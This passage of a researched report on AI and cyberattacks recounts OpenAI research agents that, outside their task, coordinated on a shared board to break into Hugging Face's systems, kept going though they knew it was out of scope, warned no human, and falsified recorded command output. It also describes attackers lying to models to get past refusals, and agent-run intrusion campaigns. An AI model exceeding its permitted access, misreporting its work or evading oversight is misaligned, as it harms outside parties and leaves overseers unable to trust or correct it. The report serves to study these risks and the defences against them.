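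About 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. Agents divided the work among themselves, and a few assigned tasks to the others. To get results that would help other agents, some ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances. One coordinator approved such an experiment on the condition that the volunteer accepted "permadeath".

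OpenAI thinks the agents learned this behaviour in training where they were supposed to collaborate using a purpose-built tool. The board made the intrusion much worse than one agent's misconduct would have been, because hundreds of agents could use a credential that one of them had found.

### Agents that knew they were out of scope

In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. They found no case of an agent concluding that the test's designers wanted it to hack Hugging Face. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

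At least one agent inferred that another had uploaded malicious datasets, called the activity malicious and declined to take part. Others refused only specific actions. An agent with a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's servers decided not to use it for that, but kept using other stolen credentials. Another asked the board whether it should use an e-mail credential it had found on the hijacked Modal application to ask a researcher for access to a private dataset. A second agent vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the agent that had asked obeyed.

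No agent warned a human, and a scan of all the transcripts found only three to six that considered telling anyone. Some thought it was not their job, and others saw no way to do it. A simple channel for reporting problems might have produced a warning, though probably only from a few agents. The rest knew they were breaking the rules and carried on, which suggests that clearer rules alone would not have stopped them.

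The agents also tried to falsify the records of their work. At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contain commands whose recorded output is false. The examples the investigators found were small experiments, and the agents' reasoning was nearly always about the automated scorer rather than human readers. But the agents sometimes misled people at Hugging Face, for example by describing a malicious change to its code as a routine diagnostic.

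OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors, but Wijk and colleagues found false output in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two statements may refer to different runs or records. Either way, a record that an agent can alter is little better evidence than the agent's own account of what it did.

### The limits of the outside investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate about events between 26 June and 13 July. The agreement excluded the incidents in May, the attack on OpenAI's network, the quality of OpenAI's response and whether similar incidents had happened before. They could not test the research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it, and they had to ask OpenAI for data rather than retrieve it themselves.

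OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information from the investigators' report, and it removed details including the exact number of agents and the size of their budgets. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, nothing OpenAI removed was important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. The investigators also acknowledge that they knew a report could discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their findings.

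A more serious weakness of the method is that the investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They did so because many transcripts were millions of tokens long, far too long for three people to read in six days. The model made mistakes that they did not catch for some time. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent's change to Hugging Face's code was malicious and deceptive. The investigators did not notice it lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

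These problems affect some findings more than others. The counts of agents and messages are probably about right, because they come from a copy of the message board and simple text searches. The findings about what the agents wanted, and how rarely they tried to deceive people, depend much more on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgement. OpenAI is the only source for the warnings of May and June, but a company has little reason to invent a story in which its staff saw a problem and let it continue.

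### Barriers broken and barriers missing

Other developers soon disclosed their own cases. On 30 July, Anthropic said that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

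On 4 August, AISI published a disclosure about its 122 test runs, the third such announcement in two weeks. Alspach (2026) suggested in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* that such incidents could remain common.

In a later case, a mistake in setting up a test gave one of Meta's models internet access it was not supposed to have, and the model exploited a vulnerability in an outside service, according to IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem*. Irregular, which was running the test for Meta, said that the model had not escaped from a sandbox and that the attack was not sophisticated.

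In September, the *New York Times* reported at least four more incidents involving OpenAI's agents. According to Slashdot's summary of the report, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026), agents hacked or tried to break into government and university websites without being instructed to. In one incident, the agent had only been asked to retrieve some data.

| Case | When | Model | What the agents reached or attacked | Barrier between the agents and the internet |
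|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 8–13 July 2026 | Research model, GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 production workers, credentials, private code | Broken |
| OpenAI, its own research network | 9–19 July 2026 | Unreleased models | Control of a cluster, 956 secrets | Not needed, as the target was internal |
| OpenAI, government and university websites | 2026, one in May | Not named | At least four break-ins or attempts | Not reported |
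| Anthropic | From April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, an internal model | Three organisations | Missing, because of misconfigured tests |
| Meta | 2026 | Not named | One outside service | Missing, because of a misconfigured test |

Agents that break out of a sandbox through previously unknown flaws show a high level of skill. Preventing these escapes requires multiple barriers, so that the others hold if one contains a flaw nobody knows about. An agent that has internet access by mistake shows what it will do with an opportunity, even if the attack itself is easy. A developer can prevent many incidents of this kind by checking the set-up before a test.

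An intrusion usually involves two barriers, one around the agent and one around the outside system. In Meta's case, the barrier around the agent was missing, but the model still had to get past the other one. The Hugging Face incident involved software flaws and available credentials at both barriers. On OpenAI's side, the agents exploited unknown flaws in Artifactory and built their message board with a shared login that OpenAI had given them. On Hugging Face's side, they started with credentials that users had left in public and also exploited flaws in the company's software.

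The cases where barriers were missing are probably more relevant to most organisations. Few companies keep their agents in anything like OpenAI's sandbox, and misconfiguration is common. An agent that will exploit an outside service when it has internet access can cause trouble even if it can't discover a zero-day.

Agents built outside the leading laboratories may also have the necessary skill. Matt Suiche, an engineer at the security company Tolmo, told Daily Sabah that his company's agents already produce results like those in the Hugging Face intrusion without using the latest models. Tolmo sells AI security products and Suiche gave no details, so his claim is weak evidence, but cheaper models have been able to cross a simulated network in other tests.

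### Why the cases do not give a rate

These incidents show that an AI agent will sometimes break into a stranger's system without being told to, but they don't show how often this happens.

The Hugging Face intrusion comes closest to showing how often agents enter real systems. About 700 agents took part, but Wijk and colleagues could say only that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands. The share that joined the attack would be 3.5% if there were 20,000 agents and about 0.8% if there were 90,000. These rates would not apply to other work, because OpenAI had given the agents a hacking test with many impossible tasks. The agents also influenced one another, so it may be more accurate to count the episode as one event than as 700. For the Anthropic, Meta and government website cases, the number of runs without an incident is unknown.

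The count of incidents also depends on how hard people look. OpenAI reconstructed the events of May only when it investigated those of July, and the May attempt on a government website became public in September. Developers may find more cases as they search old records, which would not mean that agents are getting worse. The count also excludes undetected cases, which may be the ones in which the agent was most careful.

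### The defence that these were only tests

Developers reply that the incidents are weak evidence of how the products people use behave. OpenAI points out that the agents ran without the cyber classifiers, detailed instructions and automatic reviews that protect its products, and that the main model was a prototype it never intended to release. After the incident, it repeated some ExploitGym tests with the instructions and harness it uses in its products. According to preliminary results, these could reduce the tendency to compromise outside infrastructure by more than 99%. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous steps in the transcripts OpenAI tried it on.

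Experts at IBM similarly say that the models were aggressively pursuing goals researchers had given them, in conditions far removed from ordinary use, and did not spontaneously decide to attack. They also mention a more hopeful result from Anthropic, whose latest model stopped pursuing its target once it recognised that it had reached the real internet.

The Hugging Face case does not show that an office assistant with its safeguards on is likely to attack another company. But the agents did enter Hugging Face's servers, and the company had not agreed to take part in a test. Developers also have to train and test every model before they can release it, often with fewer safeguards than customers get, so agents will keep running under these conditions.

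Some of the incidents began during ordinary tasks rather than hacking tests. The agent that tried to get through Artifactory on 8 May was filling in a spreadsheet, and the one that attacked a government website that month was retrieving data. IBM's point about offensive goals doesn't apply to either agent.

The hundredfold reduction, which OpenAI measured on ExploitGym, is encouraging but hard to interpret because nobody outside the company knows the rate before or after it. OpenAI's simulation of tasks from its own staff is a better guide to ordinary work. Serious misbehaviour in that simulation was rare but occurred with both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol.

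## Trials and recorded campaigns of people attacking with AI

People who attack with AI already have a motive, so the important question is how much the system adds to their skill. Researchers call this improvement "uplift" and can measure it by having people attempt the same attacks with and without AI. Records of real campaigns show what attackers achieved with AI, but researchers can seldom tell from them how much the attackers could have done without it.

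### A trial with 157 people

AISI commissioned RAND, an American non-profit research institute, to run such a trial between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND randomly divided 157 people, some novices and some with technical experience, into two nearly equal groups (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). One group could use leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The control group had no AI. The challenges covered network operations, exploiting an operating system, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and included three complete attacks of differing difficulty.

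In general, AI made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed the attacks. Nearly everyone failed the harder ones, with or without it. On the easiest attack, novices' completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI than without it, while for technical participants the difference was 5 points. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, but that could also be due to chance.

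A trial of this size could easily miss a real effect. If, for example, each group had 40 novices and about half of them finished the easiest attack, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 22 percentage points either way. The trial would then miss a true improvement of 18 points about two-thirds of the time. On the harder attacks, an improvement could show up only if it was large enough for people to finish the attack. The finding is good evidence that 2025 chatbots did not turn novices into competent attackers, but weaker evidence that they gave novices no help.

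The help novices did get from AI came mostly at the beginning. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue, rather than helping them at every step. Refusals also slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI were refused at least once, and 40% of those participants had to follow up three or more times.

### The same challenges with agents

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers used simple prompts that showed no real knowledge of hacking and stepped in only when a process hung. They concluded that by April 2026 anyone able to install Claude Code could carry out attacks that technically trained people had failed to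 complete when given chatbots and eight hours.

The two results are compatible because they measure different things. In the trial, a person had to understand the chatbot's advice, act on it and work out what had gone wrong. Claude Code runs the commands and reads the results itself, so the user's lack of skill matters much less. The models used with Claude Code were also newer. RAND changed both the model and the way of using it, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Running GPT-5 in a harness like Claude Code, or using Opus 4.6 only as a chatbot, would help separate the two effects.

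The follow-up also tested agents rather than novices. It is reasonable to infer that a novice could have written the same prompts, but the follow-up did not test this. Some of the speed may have come from reusing the same targets, since Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress that another had left behind. Nobody was defending the machines, which is also true of the simulated company that several models have now taken over in AISI's tests.

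A hacking competition on the training platform Hack The Box provides a rough comparison with more people. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, about 73% of 120 teams using AI agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 human teams. The advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams, which fits RAND's tentative evidence that novices gain most. But teams chose whether to use AI, so those that did may have been keener or more skilled to begin with.

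### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. Agents found vulnerabilities, collected credentials, moved through networks, copied private data, and sorted it by intelligence value. They gained access to some major technology companies and government agencies.

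Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign. If each of the 30 targets counts as one campaign, people made 120 to 180 of these decisions in total. People also chose the targets, as a passage from the report quoted in El lado del mal's *CTC-1002* (2025) shows.

*Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act*, by the market research firm Forrester, argues that the attack "wasn’t quite autonomous nor fully agentic". That seems right, and the percentage is hard to interpret. An agent that runs thousands of routine commands can do 90% of the work by volume while people make every decision that matters. The percentage could also differ depending on whether it measures commands, hours or completed stages.

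Nobody outside the company can easily settle the question because, as Forrester notes, only AI vendors can see enough of how attackers use their platforms. The case embarrassed Anthropic, which promotes its concern for safety, so there is some reason to believe the basic facts. But it also advertised how much Anthropic's product can do, which is a reason to be careful with the word "first" and the 80% to 90% figure.

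Forrester wanted Anthropic to describe the attack using ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) later used ATT&CK for Anthropic to describe the activity of 832 accounts linked to misuse. They argue that an attacker's technical sophistication and range of techniques, the usual signs of how dangerous an attacker is, are poor guides if the attacker can get them from a model.

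### One hacker and more than 1,200 websites

In October 2026 Reuters reported on a Chinese-speaking hacker who had left almost all the work to AI agents. NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies* says that the campaign began on 25 September and aimed mainly at online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. In about three weeks the agents attacked more than 1,200 sites and broke into those of more than 100 companies. The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, estimated that the agents had used about $5,000 worth of tokens.

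Taking the round numbers, the cost per breach, the success rate and the cost per attempt are:

$5,000 ÷ 100 = $50

100 ÷ 1,200 ≈ 8.3%

$5,000 ÷ 1,200 ≈ $4.17

The Ritz Herald's *One Hacker, $5,000, More Than 100 Breaches* gives NorForge's own figures as a success rate of around 10% and a cost of about $5 per task. Rounding in "more than 100" and "more than 1,200" could explain the small difference. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* notes that the $5,000 is an estimate. It covers only the tokens, not the servers or time the hacker also needed. It isn't certain which models the agents used, though Fagerland thought it was probably Claude Code with a DeepSeek model.

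The campaign ran on Cairn, a free program that coordinates several agents working on one problem. Fagerland had searched the internet for copies of Cairn that users had left open to anyone, and found about two dozen in use for malicious work. He could read the hacker's instructions through these copies and watch the agents choose their next steps. In one case, the agents found no flaws in a large company's main application, searched public records for related machines, and broke into a control panel after hours of trial and error. Fagerland had assumed that such agents would need some supervision, according to IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'*.

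This is much more direct evidence of autonomy than Anthropic's percentage, because it comes from watching the agents at work. It still wouldn't show anything the hacker did outside Cairn, such as checking the list of sites beforehand. NorForge also stands to gain from the publicity, but Reuters, which has no such interest, identified victims from the Cairn records and contacted them itself.

Some of the companies confirmed breaches, and their replies suggest that these were fairly minor. Deere, which makes farm equipment, said it had taken remedial action and had seen no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said it had lost control of a separate site that held only product support information. The engine manufacturer Cummins said it was still investigating, and two smaller businesses acknowledged breaches. Reuters could not establish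 how much data the agents took, if any.

For most of the other companies, the evidence of a breach comes from the agents' own records. Agents sometimes report false successes, so the true number of breaches could be lower. If a fifth of the claims were false, the cost per breach would rise only to about $63. The true cost would have to be at least ten times the estimate to deter a criminal with a reasonable hope of stealing card details.

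HuffPost Greece (2026) describes two similar cases that the Israeli company Gambit Security reported. In one, Russian-speaking attackers used the programming tool Cursor to breach seven organisations. In the other, agents helped attackers breach 25 companies and steal at least 600,000 credit cards, which suggests that more can be at stake than a product support page.

### An agent caught by a decoy

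In October 2026, the security software company Symantec described an attacker's AI agent that it had found that summer through a honeypot, an online decoy made to look like an unprotected AI service. The attacker's program treated the decoy as a working model and sent it a complete set of instructions. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that these instructions described about 74 tools and allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval. The agent was meant to find targets, break in, steal databases and credentials, and install cryptocurrency-mining software.

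Symantec inferred the agent's autonomy from its design because the honeypot did not run the attacker's tools. The company could see what the operator wanted a model to do, but it never observed a model carrying this out. The agent was permitted up to 100,000 actions, but that limit is little evidence of whether it could follow a plan for that long. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* notes that Symantec's report doesn't give a number of victims. The honeypot received more than 127,000 requests, but these came from tens of thousands of addresses and are not a count of this agent's attacks.

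The operator in this case planned to run the agent on other people's models, a practice security companies call LLMjacking. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) explains that this passes the cost to the model's owner, hides the attacker's identity and avoids the risk of a ban. Mandiant, Google's incident response company, has dealt with such thefts where charges exceeded $100,000 in a day, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). At $50 per breach, $100,000 would pay for 2,000 breaches.

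### The attack on Perplexity

An attacker seeking access to frontier models used an AI agent to attack Perplexity, an AI search company, for about two weeks in late October and early November 2026. The attacker wanted credentials for Amazon Bedrock, a service that gives customers access to models from several developers. Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026) reports that the agent used more than 40 throwaway accounts and, at its busiest, sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. Perplexity says its controls blocked every attempt to reach internal services, other users' data or credentials.

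Two other companies did worse. At one, the agent found a customer's credential in a code version history. Someone had deleted it from the current version but never cancelled it, and it gave the agent administrator control of that customer's workspace. At the other, the agent entered a demonstration system through a management page that was open to the internet, and spent 15 hours collecting passwords and other secrets. The agent still did not reach Bedrock at either company.

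Perplexity learned of these break-ins by tracing the attack to a server that the attacker had left open, with more than 10,000 readable files. The agent had run on Cairn here too. NDTV Profit's *'13 Minutes, 48,000 Requests'* (2026) reports that one set of files shows that the agent created 276 tasks for itself over the 19.5 hours after its first instruction and worked on up to 14 at once. It recorded 37 dead ends and later used 19 of them as starting points for new work.

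Those files are good evidence that the agent planned its own work for most of a day. But Perplexity is the only source for them and did not name the other two companies, so outsiders cannot easily check the story. Perplexity also has a commercial interest in it, because its own agent product was the first to flag the attack, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026). The company did warn that agents can misread responses and exaggerate their access, and that the server was probably only part of a larger operation.

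Fagerland and Perplexity both got their evidence from attackers who had failed to secure their own systems, and Symantec got its evidence from one who did not recognise a decoy. A careful attacker would have avoided these mistakes, so the recorded cases are likely to overrepresent careless people, who may also be the most inclined to let an agent run unsupervised. More careful attackers might supervise their agents more closely and get further.

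### Whether fully autonomous attacks have now happened

In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by an international panel of experts, stated that "fully autonomous, end-to-end attacks have not been reported". The panel's explanation, quoted by TechInformed, was that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks without human help. In research settings, agents had lost track of what they were doing and failed to recover from simple errors.

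The statement was fair then, since even Anthropic's account of the 2025 campaign included human decisions. Several later cases come closer to full autonomy. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an attack in July 2026 in which agents mapped 21 government systems and copied more than 2,564 personnel records in about four days. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* calls the attack near-autonomous, though Tenable sells tools for finding weaknesses and so has a commercial interest in the threat.

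In November, Google reported that attackers had automated both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities "without a human in the loop for the first time". Its evidence again came from an exposed server, where a program called exploit_agent compared web software before and after a repair to locate the flaw, then wrote and launched an attack. A note in the program's settings described it as a pilot.

| Campaign | Known human part after the start | Known result |
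|---|---|---|
| Espionage, 2025 | Four to six key decisions per campaign | Access to some high-value targets |
| Taiwan's government, July 2026 | Not specified | 85 accounts compromised, personnel records copied |
| More than 1,200 websites, 2026 | Almost none | Access to more than 100, theft not established |
| Symantec's agent, 2026 | None intended | Unknown |
| Perplexity and two other companies, 2026 | None in one run of 19.5 hours | Two companies breached, models not reached |
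| exploit_agent, 2026 | None, according to Google | Not established, though the server held stolen data |

If "end-to-end" means from a short instruction to control of someone else's machine, the panel's statement is out of date. Fagerland's records include agents doing this to websites, and OpenAI's agents did it to Hugging Face in July without anyone asking them to. The panel's explanation is also out of date, because agents that return to failed approaches and succeed after 23 hours are evidently recovering from errors.

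Fewer recorded attacks achieved what the attacker wanted. The agent that attacked Perplexity never got the access it was sent to get, and nobody has shown that the website hacker made any money. Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks by criminals and spies three to six months from November 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. Google has a commercial reason to warn of such attacks, since it promoted its own defensive product alongside the report, as ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) shows. But Google's Mandiant was much less alarmed in March, when it wrote that it did not regard 2025 as the year in which AI directly caused breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*. The company had the same commercial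 interest then, so the change in its view probably reflects something its investigators saw.

The agents are still fairly easy to notice. Google found that current attack programs sacrifice stealth for speed, and 48,000 requests in 13 minutes are easy to detect. An attacker who needs to stay hidden in a well-monitored network for months would find the agents less useful.

### When a person supplies the intent

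In these campaigns, people with their own intent to attack relied on the AI system for much of the skill. Several attackers also lied to the model about what it was doing. One who extorted at least 17 organisations in 2025 told Claude Code it was carrying out authorised security tests under support contracts, according to Help Net Security's *Agentic AI coding assistant helped attacker breach, extort 17 distinct organizations* (2025). The espionage group posed as staff of legitimate security firms, as The Blaze's *'Unprecedented': AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting 'sophisticated' cyberattack* reports. The instructions Symantec captured presented credential theft as ordinary programming.

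A model deceived by one of these stories could have sincerely described its purpose as helping a client with security, and the victims would still have lost their data. The model's stated intent protects nobody in such a case, because the attacker's purpose is the one that matters.

A model's readiness to refuse is a better safeguard than a statement of purpose. Refusals slowed RAND's participants, and a developer that notices misuse can close the account. But most participants who met a refusal needed fewer than three follow-ups to get past it, and an attacker can switch to a stolen account or to an open-weight model without safeguards.

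The record of human hackers is also less reassuring when people misuse AI agents, because agents let one person attack far more targets. Someone working around the clock and spending 23 hours on each successful break-in could manage about 22 in three weeks. One hacker's agents reported more than 100 break-ins in that time and worked on over a thousand other sites. In November, the US Federal Bureau of Investigation warned that ARTEX, another free attack program, lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against many targets at once.

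A person is behind each of these campaigns, so the threat of prison still applies, and several left evidence on open servers. But investigators usually find that evidence after the break-in, and whether an attack succeeded depended mostly on the target's security. Perplexity's checks blocked the agent without identifying who had sent it. The same agent got into two other companies through a forgotten credential and an exposed demonstration page.

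## Dependence on connected infrastructure and the speed of repair

An intruder could do far more harm by reaching the controller of a town's water pumps than by getting into a product support site. The damage also depends on how many other machines fail at once and how long people take to repair them. Internet scans give a rough idea of how many important machines are within reach, and past failures show how long recovery takes.

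### Counting exposed devices

A device is exposed if anyone on the internet can connect to it. Monitoring companies such as Censys and Shodan look for exposed devices by sending connection requests to a vast number of internet addresses and recording the replies. Industrial controllers are easy to recognise because they use specialised automation protocols. Censys' *Research Report* explains that most of these protocols have no authentication, so a controller may accept commands from anyone who can reach it.

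Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) reports roughly 134,000 exposed industrial control hosts worldwide. About 70% of them (some 94,000) are on consumer and mobile networks. The registered owner of a mobile address is often the phone company, so a researcher who finds an exposed pump controller may have no way to warn the people who run it.

Other counts are quite different. Bitsight's *180,000 ICS/OT Devices and Counting* gives a higher figure in its title. According to SecurityWeek's *ICS Security*, Censys counted more than 145,000 systems in 2024, while a Shodan search showed about 110,000. Censys's total has not necessarily fallen since then, because its 2024 figure counts services and its 2026 figure counts hosts, which can each run several services.

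Counts of a single manufacturer's controllers vary even more. On 30 July 2026, Censys found 4,148 exposed Rockwell hosts worldwide, and the security company Flare found 1,610 over the same period. Flare's *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks* argues that both counts are valid and that unstated choices of method affect the total more than real changes in exposure do.

Decoys (honeypots) are another source of error. Scanners try to filter them out, but *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (2025) points out that scanners probably mistake some decoys for real devices and some real devices for decoys. The same problem affects counts of medical equipment. One six-month scan found 3,806 publicly accessible servers for medical images, fewer than 1% of which had effective authorization. *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (2026) notes that the researchers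 who ran this scan tried to remove decoys but did not explain how, and that earlier studies did not account for decoys at all.

A scan also can't show what an attack would do. *A Scan-Based Analysis of Internet-Exposed IoT Devices Using Shodan Data* (2026) describes its data as a snapshot from outside, taken without logging in or seeing how the devices were configured. Many exposed devices are not in factories or waterworks. Hackread's *US and Europe Account for 73% of Global Exposed ICS Systems* reports that over half of some 40,000 exposed systems in the United States used protocols for building controls, and about 18,000 were more likely to be industrial. But scans miss controllers reachable only from inside a company's network, where an agent with a stolen login might already be.

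There is also no clear trend in the exposure of industrial systems. The SANS Internet Storm Center recorded a rise of about 30,000 in exposed systems over the three years to 2024. Censys' *ICS & Iran, Part 2* found that exposure of four products that had interested Iranian attackers fell by between 2.8% and 30.9% from June 2025 to March 2026. Exposed AI services, however, are becoming more common. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Censys found them at more than 294,000 addresses in early 2026, up from 183,000 in October 2025. The attacker whom Symantec caught with a decoy was looking for such services to hijack.

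People attack exposed controllers. Water utilities in at least seven American states reported incidents from 27 July 2026, and Flare says some lost control of their equipment. These attacks do not require an AI system, but an AI agent could check far more devices than a person could.

### Five failures and how long they lasted

Past failures are a better guide to harm than device counts are. The figures below are approximate and come from the companies involved, investigators and governments.

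| Event | Reach | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Mirai botnet, 2016 | Up to 600,000 infected devices, and many popular websites hard to reach | Websites back within hours |
| Ukraine's grid, 2015 | 225,000 customers without power | One to six hours |
| Ukraine's grid, 2016 | A fifth of Kyiv's electricity consumption | About an hour |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | A pipeline carrying 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast | Restart after five days |
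| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | 8.5 million Windows computers | Ten days for 99% of machines |

Mirai was a self-spreading program that took over cameras, video recorders and home routers that still had factory passwords, so it needed no new flaw. Each infected device was trivial on its own, but together they formed a botnet, a group of machines under one person's command. In October 2016, somebody used the combined traffic of a Mirai botnet to flood Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and for parts of a day many people could not reach Twitter or Netflix. Restarting an infected camera removed the program, but Mirai could reinfect it within minutes if the owner hadn't changed the password.

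The Ukrainian attacks took far more preparation. In 2015, the attackers spent months inside the networks of three regional electricity companies before using the companies' own controls to cut the power. They also disabled equipment the companies needed to run substations remotely, so staff drove to the substations and restored power by hand. Parts of the grid remained under manual control long afterwards. In 2016, attackers used a program designed for grid equipment to shut down a substation near Kyiv.

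At Colonial Pipeline, criminals got in through an old remote-access account with a leaked password. Their ransomware locked business computers, and investigators found no sign that it had reached the pipeline's controls. The company shut the pipeline down as a precaution, so the criminals stopped a major fuel supply without needing to know how to operate a pipeline. Petrol stations in the south-eastern states ran dry, partly because of panic buying.

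On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike accidentally crashed computers in airports, hospitals and banks around the world. Its security software runs deep inside Windows and updates itself automatically, and an update that day made the software try to read a value that wasn't there.

In each case the main service was back within hours or days, but the people making repairs usually faced one cause and an attacker who did not keep coming back. An AI agent that kept attacking during the repairs, or attacked many utilities at once, could make recovery much slower.

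### Why machines fail together

CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed often couldn't download the correction. Technicians had to work on many of them one at a time.

Suppose that a company has 10,000 computers and 20 technicians, each of whom can repair four computers an hour. On an ordinary day, ten computers fail for unrelated reasons, and the technicians can fix them all in a quarter of an hour. If one faulty update disables every computer, the repairs take:

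10,000 ÷ (20 × 4) = 125 hours

That is more than five days of continuous work. Each repair is no harder than before, but the company has only enough technicians to handle scattered failures. It also can't easily borrow technicians from neighbouring companies if those companies run the same software.

Many organisations use the same operating systems, cloud services and security products, so a fault in one of these can cause failures at otherwise unconnected organisations. An attacker who controlled such a product's updates could do at least as much damage as CrowdStrike did by mistake, and would have no reason to withdraw the update. This is a plausible route for an AI agent, since GPT-6 Astra tried to reach targets through other people's software in AISI's simulation. But taking control of a major supplier's updates would be much harder than the attack in that test.

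A supplier can limit the damage from a faulty update by sending each update to a small share of customers first, as CrowdStrike has done since the failure. Shared software also makes some repairs faster, because one correction can protect millions of machines if they can still receive it.

### The industrial control range

AISI's seven-step cyber range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The attacker has to get through both office technology and operational technology, and nobody defends either. In AISI's study of seven models, the newest were the first that could reliably complete any steps. They averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run got past the third.

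Claude Mythos Preview also failed to finish Cooling Tower when AISI first tested it in April 2026. It got stuck in the office part of the range, so AISI cautions that the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. GPT-5.5 did not finish either. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so.

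Ten attempts leave the true success rate very uncertain. If every step were equally hard and allowed no second chance, finishing 3 times in 10 would imply the following success rate per step:

0.3^(1/7) ≈ 84%

By the same calculation, the rate was about 98% on the 32-step company network, which the same version finished 6 times in 10. The seven industrial steps are probably larger as well as harder, so the percentages don't isolate the model's skill with industrial equipment. The result does show that a model can get from office computers to industrial controls and finish the attack when nobody tries to stop it. A simulation can't show whether a real plant's relief valves, emergency switches and staff would have prevented the damage.

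### AI systems with permission to run machinery

An AI system that operates a plant can control its equipment without breaking in. Rockwell Automation, which makes industrial controllers, describes an AI application for industrial refrigeration that chooses the most energy-efficient combination of equipment in real time. The application runs continuously without an operator's intervention, and the company projects that it will save about $130,000 a year per site.

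An AI system that adjusts machine settings may be safe if it can choose only from combinations that engineers have approved. The risk grows if it can change any setting on any machine. An error, or an outsider who gains control of the system, could then cause damage without exploiting a flaw in the controllers. The changes would appear in the logs as those of an authorised system, and staff who are used to leaving the controls alone might take longer to notice the problem.

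An attacker could also influence a control system without entering it. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how false sensor readings could cause a control system that is working as designed to adjust itself in ways that damage equipment or products. A machine-learning model trained on the plant's own data could generate convincing false readings.

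Checking an AI system's decisions before they take effect would help, but industry does not yet do this well. *AI for Control Systems*, from the German physics research centre DESY, reports that practitioners in industrial automation consider the verification of AI recommendations "not handled to full satisfaction". Defensive uses need similar care, because an AI system that responds to an alarm by disconnecting a controller might stop an intruder but cause an accident. SANS, a security training organisation, sees value in using AI to detect threats and help people respond, but thinks AI is unlikely to replace engineering and security teams in such decisions for now.

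Hard-wired limits are a stronger protection. A pressure valve that opens mechanically works whatever commands an AI system sends, as long as no networked computer can override it. Advice to operators on AI access covers these limits in more detail.

### OpenAI's search for flaws in Linux

OpenAI's work on the kernel, or core, of Linux shows how far skill in cyberattack can also help defenders. Linux runs most cloud servers and, as part of Android, billions of phones. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes this work, which used an unreleased model in mid-October 2026.

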